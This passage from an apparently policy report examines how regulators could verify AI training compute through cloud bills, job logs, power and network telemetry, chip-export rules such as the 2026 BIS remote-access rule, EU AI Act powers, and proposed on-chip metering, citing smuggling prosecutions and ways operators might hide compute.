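The operator says it rented 5 million of the missing chip-hours to an outside customer, whose jobs don't appear in the operator's records because the customer ran its own scheduler. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the customer should have paid $12.5 million. The operator's bank statement shows this payment, and the customer confirms the rental. That leaves 3.4 million chip-hours unexplained, enough for 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The operator says those chips were idle.

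The official measures a sample of machines and finds that they draw 1.2 kilowatts of power per chip during a job and 0.4 when idle. The meter shows that the computing equipment used 36.6 million kilowatt-hours over the quarter. It should have used about 36.2 million if the operator's account is true, or 38.9 million if the 3.4 million chip-hours were really spent on calculation.

The extra 0.4 million kilowatt-hours would cover about 550,000 hours of hidden work. Allowing for a 2% error in the meter reading raises that to about 1.5 million hours, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The reading can also be used to check the repair records, because machines that ran while they were supposed to be off for repair would have added up to 3.6 million kilowatt-hours.

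If a busy chip averaged 1.15 kilowatts instead of 1.2, the same meter reading would leave room for about 2.5 million hours of hidden work. A 4% error in the sample matters more than the error in the meter, so the official should choose which machines to measure. Ansari adds that no published study has established how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as training.

**Network traffic.** The official asks for the switch counters and looks for the heavy traffic of a large training run on machines that had no job. The counters show such traffic for only 400,000 chip-hours, enough for about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding this to the declared model's compute gives 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, still under the threshold.

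| Records checked | Chip-hours still unexplained | FLOP they could hold at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Job and repair records | 8.4 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Payments | 3.4 million | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Electricity meter | 1.5 million | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Switch counters | 0.4 million | 5.7 × 10^23, for work spread over many machines |

If the counters are genuine, the last step rules out a large hidden training run, but not the generation of private synthetic data, which needs little traffic between machines and which the Commission also counts. If the operator had used the 1.5 million hours left by the power check to generate such data, the model's total would be about 1.06 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

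Relabeled chip-hours are harder to catch than missing ones. The declared model is about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold, which is roughly 1 million chip-hours at 40% utilization. The operator could hide that much training by mislabeling 6% of its 18 million other hours, and every total in the reconciliation would still balance. Power readings would not help much, because even if training drew 20% more power than serving users, the difference would be about 240,000 kilowatt-hours, or 0.7% of the meter reading.

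The company's sales records might help an official check its compute records. The company bills paying customers for the text it processes, and the official could estimate how many chip-hours that much text should need. Free users and internal staff aren't billed, so this would work best for a company that sells most of its output.

### Where collusion defeats the comparison

Each step in the example assumes that the holder of the other copy is independent. If the outside customer were a shell company controlled by the operator, the invoice would be real, the $12.5 million would arrive and the customer would confirm everything. The power and traffic data would also match, because the chips did work during those hours. But the 5 million chip-hours could include 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP of the operator's own training, which would bring the model's total to about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Only an inquiry into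 who owned the customer and where its money came from would reveal this.

Close business ties weaken the comparison even without a shell company. Erben and colleagues note that a cloud provider's data is weaker evidence when the provider and the developer are closely integrated or are the same company. Heim and colleagues want record-keeping to be one of cloud providers' main roles, and that role is most useful when the provider has no stake in the customer's model.

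The reconciliation starts from the number of chips the operator declares, which could itself be false. If the operator had another 4,000 chips in an undeclared building, the records for the 16,384 declared chips would still balance. The natural check is to compare the declared number with chip sellers' records.

An operator with an ordinary electricity supplier, a bank and real customers would need to deceive or recruit several organizations to keep a false account consistent. An operator that owns its building, generates its own power and serves only itself may not need to involve anyone outside the company. It would still need some of its own staff to cooperate, because the people who run the scheduler, the network and the accounts would each see part of what really happened.

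The finished model offers a check that does not depend on these records. Scaling laws relate a language model's performance to its size, data and compute. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could, in theory, use them to infer compute from benchmark scores. Better algorithms or data could also explain a surprisingly high score, so such a score would justify questions but would not show that the developer had lied. This check would not cover unreleased models.

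### False paperwork in the chip trade

Most public cases of false records concern where AI chips went, not what they were used to compute. American law restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so smugglers have a strong reason to lie about who the customer is. Prosecutors have described several of these schemes in detail.

The largest case involves servers worth about $2.5 billion. A company in Southeast Asia bought them from an American manufacturer between 2024 and 2025, according to *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 press release from the US Department of Justice. The indictment alleges that a co-founder of the manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker arranged the orders, and that the servers went on to China in unmarked boxes. The defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly prepared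 false documents naming the buyer as the final user so that the manufacturer would approve the sales.

The defendants allegedly faked equipment as well as paperwork. When the manufacturer audited the buyer's stock in August 2025, they are said to have filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas. They allegedly then moved labels and serial numbers onto some of these and reused them for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce.

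The published evidence against the defendants came from outside the sales file. Surveillance cameras recorded the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, and another man preparing the replicas. Prosecutors also cite encrypted messages in which the defendants discussed quantities, destinations in China and how to hide the scheme from the manufacturer's compliance staff.

Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, which says the manufacturer is probably Super Micro. The company is not a defendant. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and is due to stand trial on 2 November 2026, and that the manager, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is a fugitive. The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain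 unproven.

In another case, payment records contradicted the shipping documents. Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling in a scheme that prosecutors said involved $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that shipping documents described goods such as "adapter modules". Hsu's company had almost no assets, but it had received more than $50 million in wire transfers that investigators traced to China. An official looking into an unfamiliar tenant with a large cloud bill could also ask where its money came from.

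In a related case, *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by a Commerce Department agent, accuses Benlin Yuan, president of a Virginia company that provides data-center services and cloud consulting. In the wider scheme, intermediaries allegedly claimed to be buying for customers in the United States or in countries such as Thailand, workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently fictitious brand, and export filings called the chips adapters or controllers.

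Agents began to uncover this scheme when they received information about pallets of GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later, a group that included an undercover agent visited and saw people changing the labels. After the government detained the chips, Yuan and others allegedly invented a story about the customer to tell officials. An employee of Yuan's company gave investigators information, and shipping records showed that the Houston chips had reached China through Singapore and Malaysia.

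Sellers' own checks can also catch suspicious orders. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes a $62 million order for 232 servers, supposedly for a company in Thailand. The manufacturer noticed that nobody from the Thai company was on the emails about the purchase, and the chip supplier's staff were also suspicious. The manufacturer put the order on hold and refunded the deposit. Separately, an anonymous tipster sent the Commerce Department screenshots of the buyers' emails. According to the indictment, whose claims are unproven, one of the accused later gave the manufacturer a certificate naming a different Thai company as the final user of 500 H100s.

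In these cases the false documents could agree with one another because the people behind the scheme wrote them. Bank transfers, cameras, private messages and people who talked contradicted the documents. This is encouraging for a regulator that collects evidence from several sources. However, only the schemes that failed are public, and the largest allegedly moved servers for more than a year before anyone was charged.

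The replica servers show the weakness of inspections that only count machines. They had the right shape and labels but could not run a program. Asking the buyer to switch on a few servers chosen at random would have been a much harder test to pass.

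## Who can already demand the records?

Inspectors need legal access before they can compare a job log with a bank statement or ask an operator to switch on servers. Neither the United States nor the EU has a general right to see records of chip-hours. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can question developers about their training compute, but not the cloud providers that hold a second copy of the figures. The United States instead uses export law, and since 19 November 2026 it has expected companies that sell advanced chips abroad to find out who will rent them.

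### The 2024 proposal for cloud customers

An earlier American plan dealt with cloud providers directly. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), an American provider would have had to collect the following from a foreign customer before opening an account:

- its name and address, and for an individual the places from which they would use the service
- the names of its beneficial owners, meaning people who own at least 25% of the customer or have substantial control over it
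- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the IP addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each visit.

The provider and its foreign resellers would have had to verify the customer's identity and keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it.

The proposal addressed the weakest part of a cloud provider's records, which is customer identity. Heim and colleagues had found that customers can falsify much of what they say about themselves but can hardly change their recorded hours. However, the two-year retention rule applied only to identity records, so a provider could have complied and still deleted its usage records.

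*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in a Harvard law journal, explains that a separate part of the proposal would have required providers to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would have covered the run's existence and the customer's identity and payment details. Lu objects that the draft didn't explain who would decide whether a model had that capability, or how. A provider can count chip-hours without looking at a customer's data, but it might have to look at that data to judge a model's capabilities.

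The scheme would not have covered American developers, because a provider's duties ended once it established that a customer and all its owners were American. The proposal also rested partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the proposal as not final in March 2025. The revocation also removed the legal basis for the order's reports on very large clusters, which would not have shown who used a cluster.

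### What triggers the November 2026 rule

For several years, American export controls stopped companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced chips without a license, but apparently let them rent those chips in data centers in third countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close that gap. It is an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Such a rule takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS will accept them until 19 January 2027.

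Under the rule, a seller needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable.

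Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. With 16-bit numbers the speed halves and the length doubles, so the TPP is the same, which removes the uncertainty over number formats.

Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips in a group. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) expresses the threshold in terms of hardware.

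| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Running 758 H100s takes about 1.1 megawatts, at Epoch AI's figure of 1.45 kilowatts each. BIS guidance from May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, and the 2023 executive order required reports on clusters starting at about 100,000 H100s.

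The law firm WilmerHale calls the new threshold "notably low" in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The threshold is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that a customer could have received each year without a license under the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 measure that BIS never enforced and has now withdrawn. But the older figure limited sales to a customer, whoever used the chips, while the new one counts only what a data center provides to companies linked to the listed countries. A data center with no such tenants could therefore own any number of chips without reaching the threshold.

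### Capacity without a clock

The threshold of 12 million TPP measures capacity. TPP is based on peak speed, so an idle chip counts as much as a busy one, and the threshold is a rate with no specified duration. Two hypothetical Chinese tenants of a foreign data center illustrate this, assuming 50% utilization.

| Tenant | Rental | Aggregate TPP | FLOP performed | Over the BIS threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
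| First | 1,000 H100s for one day | 15.8 million | 4.3 × 10^22 | Yes |
| Second | 700 H100s for three years | 11.1 million | 3.3 × 10^25 | No |

The second tenant could train a model using more than three times the EU's systemic-risk threshold for training compute if it took three years. The first could not reach the much lower level at which the Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose.

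A capacity test is much easier to check than a limit on training compute, because it requires neither utilization data nor a list of jobs. The take-or-pay contract in the June example would be enough for an official to check capacity, because it shows that the developer had 1,000 chips, even though it contains no information about the training run.

On-demand rentals are harder to classify because "access" could mean the number of machines a tenant is able to start or the number it actually starts, which may be much smaller. A usage file with hourly entries would at least show the largest number of chips the tenant held at once, which a monthly total would not.

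An operator also has to know whose chips to add together. WilmerHale describes the count as covering the access that companies within the rule's scope receive. On that reading, two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would put a data center over the threshold, even though neither would alone. The operator would therefore have to identify the parent companies of its smaller tenants too.

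### Linked sites and indirect customers

A company cannot stay under the threshold by spreading its chips over several connected buildings. The count extends to "linked data centers", whether the links are physical or digital. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

This covers a single operator that divides one tenant's machines among its own sites, but possibly not a tenant that divides its work among unrelated operators. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of three providers in different countries. It has 2,100 chips, or 33 million TPP, but only 11 million from each provider. If the company's own software exchanges results between the sites a few times an hour, BIS might or might not regard them as one unified whole. Each provider would also have trouble noticing the other rentals,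 because providers have no duty to pool their customer records.

The rule does cover some indirect arrangements, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It applies to remote access when a customer from an unlisted country is training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one. A bill lists the customer and the chips, but it would not show which company the customer was working for. To find out, the operator would need contracts or correspondence, or would have to rely on what the customer told it.

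### What sellers have to find out

If a seller claims not to know who will use its chips, BIS expects it to support the claim. The seller should "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the foreign data center's checks on its own customers. Those checks should cover whether anyone in Macau or the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Holland & Knight notes that this seems to cover control as well as ownership.

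If the data center can't or won't supply the information, the export rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A missing customer check therefore counts against the sale and may keep the data center from getting its chips, although a missing job log proves little by itself.

If a data center starts providing more than 12 million TPP to covered companies after the chips are delivered, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, and whoever operates or owns them needs a license, even if they had no part in the original import. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier shipping without a license has to tell the buyer about this condition. Data centers already over the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the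 effective date, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

BIS wants sellers to keep records of the data centers' customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Part 762 of the export regulations already lets officials inspect the records that companies must keep, and it requires companies to keep them for five years, which is longer than most telemetry is kept. Part 762 would preserve a seller's evidence about its customer, but it would not by itself make a foreign operator's Slurm database an export record.

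The Federal Register (2026) of 15 January set out similar conditions for licensing certain chip exports to China, including "rigorous" customer checks by the recipient to prevent unauthorized remote access.

### Monthly reports on chips

The rule separately requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Buyers with an American parent are exempt, as long as the seller reports the deliveries every month. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists what each report has to contain:

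- every party to the transaction, its role and its parent company
- the final destination, and any users other than the recipient
- each product's name, stock number, export classification, TPP and quantity
- the date of each delivery.

Reports are due on the first business day of the following month. One weakness of the reconciliation method is that it starts from the operator's own count of its chips. An official could use the reports to check that count against the quantities sellers listed in them, but only for deliveries since November 2026 to American companies' sites in five countries. The reports would not cover an American cloud provider's data centers in Ireland or Texas, and they contain nothing about utilization or jobs.

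According to the *New Toaster* article in the National Law Review, the new data-center control applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover data centers in the United States, even when a Chinese company rents chips there. The 2024 proposal would have covered those rentals because it applied to American providers and their foreign customers.

### Which records would show compliance

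An operator would need evidence on several points besides the number of chips. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) raises most of the questions in the table below. The right-hand columns apply what is known about existing records to each question.

| Question | Most useful existing record | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
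| How many chips could covered companies use? | Contracts and hourly usage files | A building lease may not list chips |
| Where is the customer's ultimate parent? | Company registers and ownership declarations | Owners behind shell companies |
| Who benefits from the computing? | The customer's own contracts | The cloud provider may never see them |
| Do several sites work as one? | Network designs and traffic counters | Sites that exchange little data |
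| Did the use change after delivery? | Dated account and usage records | Periods that the operator has deleted |
| Does the work qualify for the exemption? | The customer's code and product documents | Cloud providers normally cannot inspect either |

The exemption in the last row is for "commercial recommender systems", which choose products, services or content for users. The data center must provide the computing only for such a system, and the system cannot generate new text, images or other content. Companies that rely on the exemption must report it to BIS.

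Telemetry would be a poor way to verify those reports, which are the only part of the data-center rule that depends on purpose. A classifier that correctly labeled the work as training would not show whether the model was a recommendation system or a language model, since the two can share the same general architecture.

### Does BIS have the power?

BIS also claims an older rule already prohibited some of these rentals. Since 2023, sellers have needed a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China or another listed country. BIS now says this requirement always covered chips for a data center whose primary remote user was such a company, meaning one with more than 50% of total compute. It says companies that violated the requirement should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable".

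The result of the 50% test can depend on whether it measures capacity or use. Suppose a Chinese tenant reserves 4,500 of a data center's 10,000 chips and keeps them busy all month, while other tenants reserve the remaining 5,500 and use them half the time. The Chinese tenant has 45% of the capacity but about 62% of the chip-hours in use. BIS refers to the "remote end user of the data center computing capacity", which suggests that capacity is the measure, but the words "total compute" could support either reading. A company checking its position would need usage records back to 2023, and many operators will have kept only the invoices.

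The bureau's past statements make its position harder to defend. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it has not become law. WilmerHale concludes that BIS may lack the statutory authority for parts of the rule.

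BIS presents the rule as a "logical extension" of controls on shipping chips. This has some merit, since restrictions on buying an H100 achieve little if the same company can rent one by the hour. That is a reason for BIS to have the power, but a court would ask whether Congress had granted it.

### What the EU can ask developers

The EU's powers have a firmer legal basis and a narrower target. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission, acting through its AI Office, request a general-purpose model's documentation from the developer, along with any further information it needs to check compliance. The documentation must include the compute used in training, how long training took and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. If this information is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model and request access to it, including its source code.

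The Commission could probably request job records or chip counters as further information, because it would need them to check a figure the developer had estimated. The developer would have to supply them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that doesn't answer, or gives a misleading answer, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

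Article 91 applies to developers, so it does not cover a cloud provider that only hosted the training. The Commission could ask a developer for its cloud invoices, but it would receive the developer's copies, not the cloud provider's.

Open models leave another gap because developers that release a model under a free and open-source license, with its parameters public, do not have to prepare the standard documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. Such a developer might therefore have no file ready for inspection if it estimated its compute at slightly below 10^25 FLOP, where the accuracy of the estimate matters most. The Commission could still ask questions to determine whether the model was over the threshold.

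The Act does not require the Commission to publish its requests, so outsiders may not learn how often it asks for compute data or what it receives.

### American states and Malaysia

The frontier-AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are about transparency and safety, not usage records. California's law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer near that threshold has a reason to keep good job records, but it does not have to file them with the state. An attorney general investigating a particular company could presumably demand them as evidence, as in any other case.

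In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This would be closer to a routine check, but its value will depend on how much detail Malaysia requires and whether anyone verifies the disclosures.

A site's declared chip count and its electricity use would be more useful together. At 1.45 kilowatts each, 2,000 H100s running for a 30-day month would use about 2.1 million kilowatt-hours, or 2.7 million if cooling added 30%. If a site declared 2,000 chips and used 4 million kilowatt-hours that month, an official could ask what else was using electricity. If it used almost none, the official could ask whether the chips were still there.

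American and Malaysian officials would also have separate records of some of the same shipments. Sellers would tell BIS about deliveries to American-owned sites in Malaysia, and the data centers would report the imports to the Malaysian government. A mismatch could reveal chips that had gone elsewhere. The two governments would have to share data to find one, and Malaysia has some reason to do so, since BIS will consider a country's cooperation on enforcement when deciding on licenses.

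### Usage records and the US Constitution

If Congress required companies to hand over compute records, courts would have to consider whether the requirement violated the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. Lu argues that the answer depends on what the government asks for.

Records of how much computing a customer bought are the easier case. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court applied this to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976), and a cloud provider's record of chip-hours and payments is much like a bank's record of deposits. However, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend the doctrine to long-term phone location data, partly because such data reveals so much about a person.

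Customers have a stronger claim to protection for their code and training data. Lu notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption and "confidential computing", which isolates data inside the hardware while a program is using it. A customer that encrypts its data and keeps the keys has taken steps to shut the provider out, so it can reasonably expect privacy. Lu also warns that a provider could count as the government's agent if it monitored customers' data for no purpose of its own.

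The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Lu thinks the government could probably require providers to report routine figures such as processing power used and training time. Requiring them to give a subjective judgment would be more doubtful, and requiring them to write software that decrypts customers' data would probably be unconstitutional.

The table applies this reasoning to the records that cloud providers hold. The second row goes beyond Lu's examples.

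| Information | Why the provider has it | Likely difficulty of compelling disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours, dates and payments | To bill the customer | Low |
| Detailed telemetry | To find faults | Uncertain |
| An opinion on whether a model is dangerous | Only because the government asks | Considerable |
| Encrypted code and training data | The provider stores it but cannot read it | High |

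The legal status of telemetry is uncertain because it contains no code or data but can still reveal a model's general design. Providers already collect some of it for maintenance, which would help the government's case for demanding it. A provider that ran a classifier on the same readings only to satisfy a regulator would look more like an agent of the government.

The third-party doctrine does not apply to a developer that owns its cluster, because the developer has not given its job records to anyone else. The government can still demand business records, but the Supreme Court held in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) that hotels must have a chance to seek independent review before handing their guest registers to the police. A compute law that allowed inspections on demand without a chance for such review could be unconstitutional for the same reason.

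### The cost of asking

Companies reasonably complain about the work involved. Holland & Knight expects the export rule to create "a significant new compliance burden" across the supply chain. The lawyers Stankey, Halm and colleagues used similar language about the checks, reports and record-keeping in the 2024 proposal. Chip-hour records alone should add little cost, because cloud providers already meter chip-hours. Establishing who ultimately owns each customer is the expensive part, and the export rule requires it even when the customer has done nothing unusual.

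The rule could also punish disorganized operators along with dishonest ones, since being unable to provide information has the same consequence as refusing. Europe's data centers seem to have faced no penalty for missing energy reports, but a data center that cannot answer a chip seller's questions may lose its supply of chips, which is a far stronger incentive to keep good records.

Customers lose some privacy under either system, but different people receive the information. Under the 2024 proposal, the cloud provider would have kept identity records, limited others' access to them and disclosed them only where the law allowed. Under the export rule, the data center can pass information about a tenant's ownership to its server seller, which can pass it to BIS. A tenant may not want either company to know who its investors are. The seller would usually need only a statement, which officials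 can check, that no covered company exceeded the threshold, but a seller worried about penalties has reason to ask for the full list.

European privacy law complicates demands for records that identify people, such as the login names in a Slurm database or the names of a company's owners. The General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to disclose personal data when EU or national law requires it, but an order from an American agency does not automatically count as such a requirement. The regulation also requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, while a compute regulator would want them to keep old job records. Replacing login names with codes would largely satisfy both aims, because an official adding up chip-hours rarely needs to know which engineer submitted a job.

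## How do the records compare with metering on the chip?

Most of the records that officials can demand come from the company they are checking. An on-chip meter would give them a count of operations that the company could not easily change, but chipmakers do not yet sell a chip with one. Even a perfect meter would not show which model the operations were used for, so officials would still need some of the other records.

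### Three designs

Ansari describes three ways to build a meter.

James Petrie's design spreads thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs to work. A regulator would issue signed licenses that give every block an allowance. The block subtracts from its allowance with each computation it permits, and shuts off its piece of logic when the allowance runs out. The regulator would not necessarily need a report from the chip, because its licenses would cap the work the chip could have done.

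Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks, but no single casing protects them all. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defenses against someone who reads secrets from the chip's power draw or disrupts its circuits with voltage spikes.

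*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie and three co-authors, proposes flexHEG, a design that places a second processor between the AI chip and the rest of the machine. This processor would have access to everything that goes into and out of the chip, and to part of the chip's internal state. It would add up the operations, then sign and encrypt the total so that nobody could alter it on the way to a regulator.

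A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both processors. If someone broke in, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who got through it would defeat the whole meter. All the chip's traffic would pass through the guarantee processor, and Ansari says published work has not yet addressed how much this would slow the chip.

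The extra processor might not need to be new. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), many AI chips already contain small reprogrammable processors that probably handle management and security. These have direct access to the chip's state and would be harder for an attacker to reach because they are on the same piece of silicon.

**Counters that chips already have.** An H100 can already count its FLOP, instructions, memory accesses and data traffic. A RAND Corporation report suggests adding logic that compares these counts with a maximum written into a license. It also describes a scheme that would slow a chip to 1% of its normal speed when its license expired. Using existing counters is the cheapest of the three designs, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a dishonest operator, because software can reach the counters.

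Reading the counters in detail can also slow down the program being measured. Rahman and Tajdari cite a monitoring system that used one of Nvidia's debugging tools and added 1,200% to 5,300% to a program's running time. Lighter tools exist, such as the one the Shanghai laboratory used every 15 seconds, but a permanent meter would need a fast way to read a protected count.

### When could meters arrive?

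Ansari rates on-chip metering as technically plausible but says it has no working prototypes. The blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* mentions a successful demonstration of an early flexHEG prototype in November 2024. A single blog post is weak evidence, and even if it is accurate, it may not contradict Ansari's rating, because an early prototype can fall far short of a meter that withstands attack inside a commercial chip.

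Ansari's time estimate comes from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They expected leading chip companies to take 18 months to 4 years to develop the new features, and expected another 4 years to pass before enough chips in use had them. If the companies started in January 2027, the first metered chips would appear between mid-2028 and early 2031 and become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

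The closest thing to a legal requirement for on-chip metering is an American bill about where chips are. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed the package. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them.

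The compliance mechanism could be hardware, firmware, software or a periodic audit at the buyer's site. An exporter might therefore comply without changing the chip, and a compliant chip need not count operations.

Chip companies have an interest in exaggerating how hard such features are. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman and cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

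Tracking a chip's location is much easier than metering its use. In one method Ansari describes, a server at a known location sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. The signal cannot travel faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance between them. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

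Location checks would still help account for compute, because signed replies from each chip would make it harder for an operator to under-report how many chips it has.

### Chips that companies already own

Metering circuits in a new chip design would not be present in chips already in use. Epoch AI estimates that the five American developers with the most computing power had about 6 million H100-equivalents combined at the end of 2025.

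Older chips without meters will matter for as long as they work, because the legal thresholds do not rise as chips get faster. At 50% utilization, 10,000 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in 23 days, and they will still be able to do so in 2032. If metered chips became common, the older ones would become more attractive to anyone who wanted to avoid metering.

Chipmakers might be able to add a basic meter to some existing chips through a firmware update. An H100 checks the signature on its firmware when it starts, so an operator could not simply install a version that undercounted. But according to the RAND report, the H100's security features do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack. A meter added this way also could not count work the chip did before the update.

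*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers chips that would work only under internationally agreed rules. According to the paper, even this plan would probably begin with less technical methods, such as satellite images, to find chip factories and perhaps older clusters. Once officials had found an older cluster, they would have to rely on its ordinary records or on inspectors.

### The four kinds of evidence

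| | Cloud bills | Job records | Telemetry | On-chip meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they measure | Chip-hours, or only the capacity under contract | Chip-hours that each job held | Chip activity, power, memory use and traffic | Operations performed |
| Completeness | Good for one provider, blind to the others | Depends on the operator's settings | Often lost after days or weeks | Complete for chips that have a meter |
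| Who could falsify them | The provider | The operator | The operator | Someone who defeats the chip's protection, or the company that controls its firmware |
| Clusters that developers own | Not covered | Covered, if the operator keeps records and hands them over | Covered, on the same conditions | Covered |
| Availability | Now | Now, if the operator has turned them on | Now, for recent work | About 5½ to 8 years until widespread |
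| Cost | Very low | Low | Moderate, for storage and analysis | High, for new chip designs and secure hardware |
| Secrets exposed | The customer, and the size and timing of its project | Staff names, teams and job names | Possibly the model's general design | Few, if only a total leaves the chip |

A meter on the chip would remove the need for assumptions about utilization, so it could settle cases that a bill leaves open. Its count would still differ from the legal total, because it would include the repeated calculations that the European Commission lets developers leave out.

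**Completeness.** Meters on the chips would be more accurate than bills, and they would not lose any of a run's operations if it moved between providers. But each chip would report only its own total, and cloud chips pass from one customer to another. To add up one customer's operations at three providers, an official would still need the providers' records of who had which chips on which dates.

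**Falsification.** A meter would reduce the need to trust the operator, but officials would have to trust the chipmaker more. Whoever signs the firmware could change what the meter counts, and a hidden flaw in the design could affect every chip in a production run. Ansari considers such a flaw a more serious threat from a hostile state than attacks on individual chips, because opening and editing thousands of them would be uneconomical. Petrie and his co-authors want the guarantee processor's design to be open source so that outsiders can check it.

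A meter that reported one number a day would reveal much less confidential information than a job database or a telemetry stream. But the guarantee processor would have access to all the data entering and leaving the chip, so an attacker who broke into it could learn far more than the regulator was supposed to.

Metering circuits would take up little space on a chip, but their designers would have to protect them from an attacker who has the chip in a laboratory. Every buyer would share the cost of that protection, including weather centers and others that never train a language model.

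### Which model did the operations go into?

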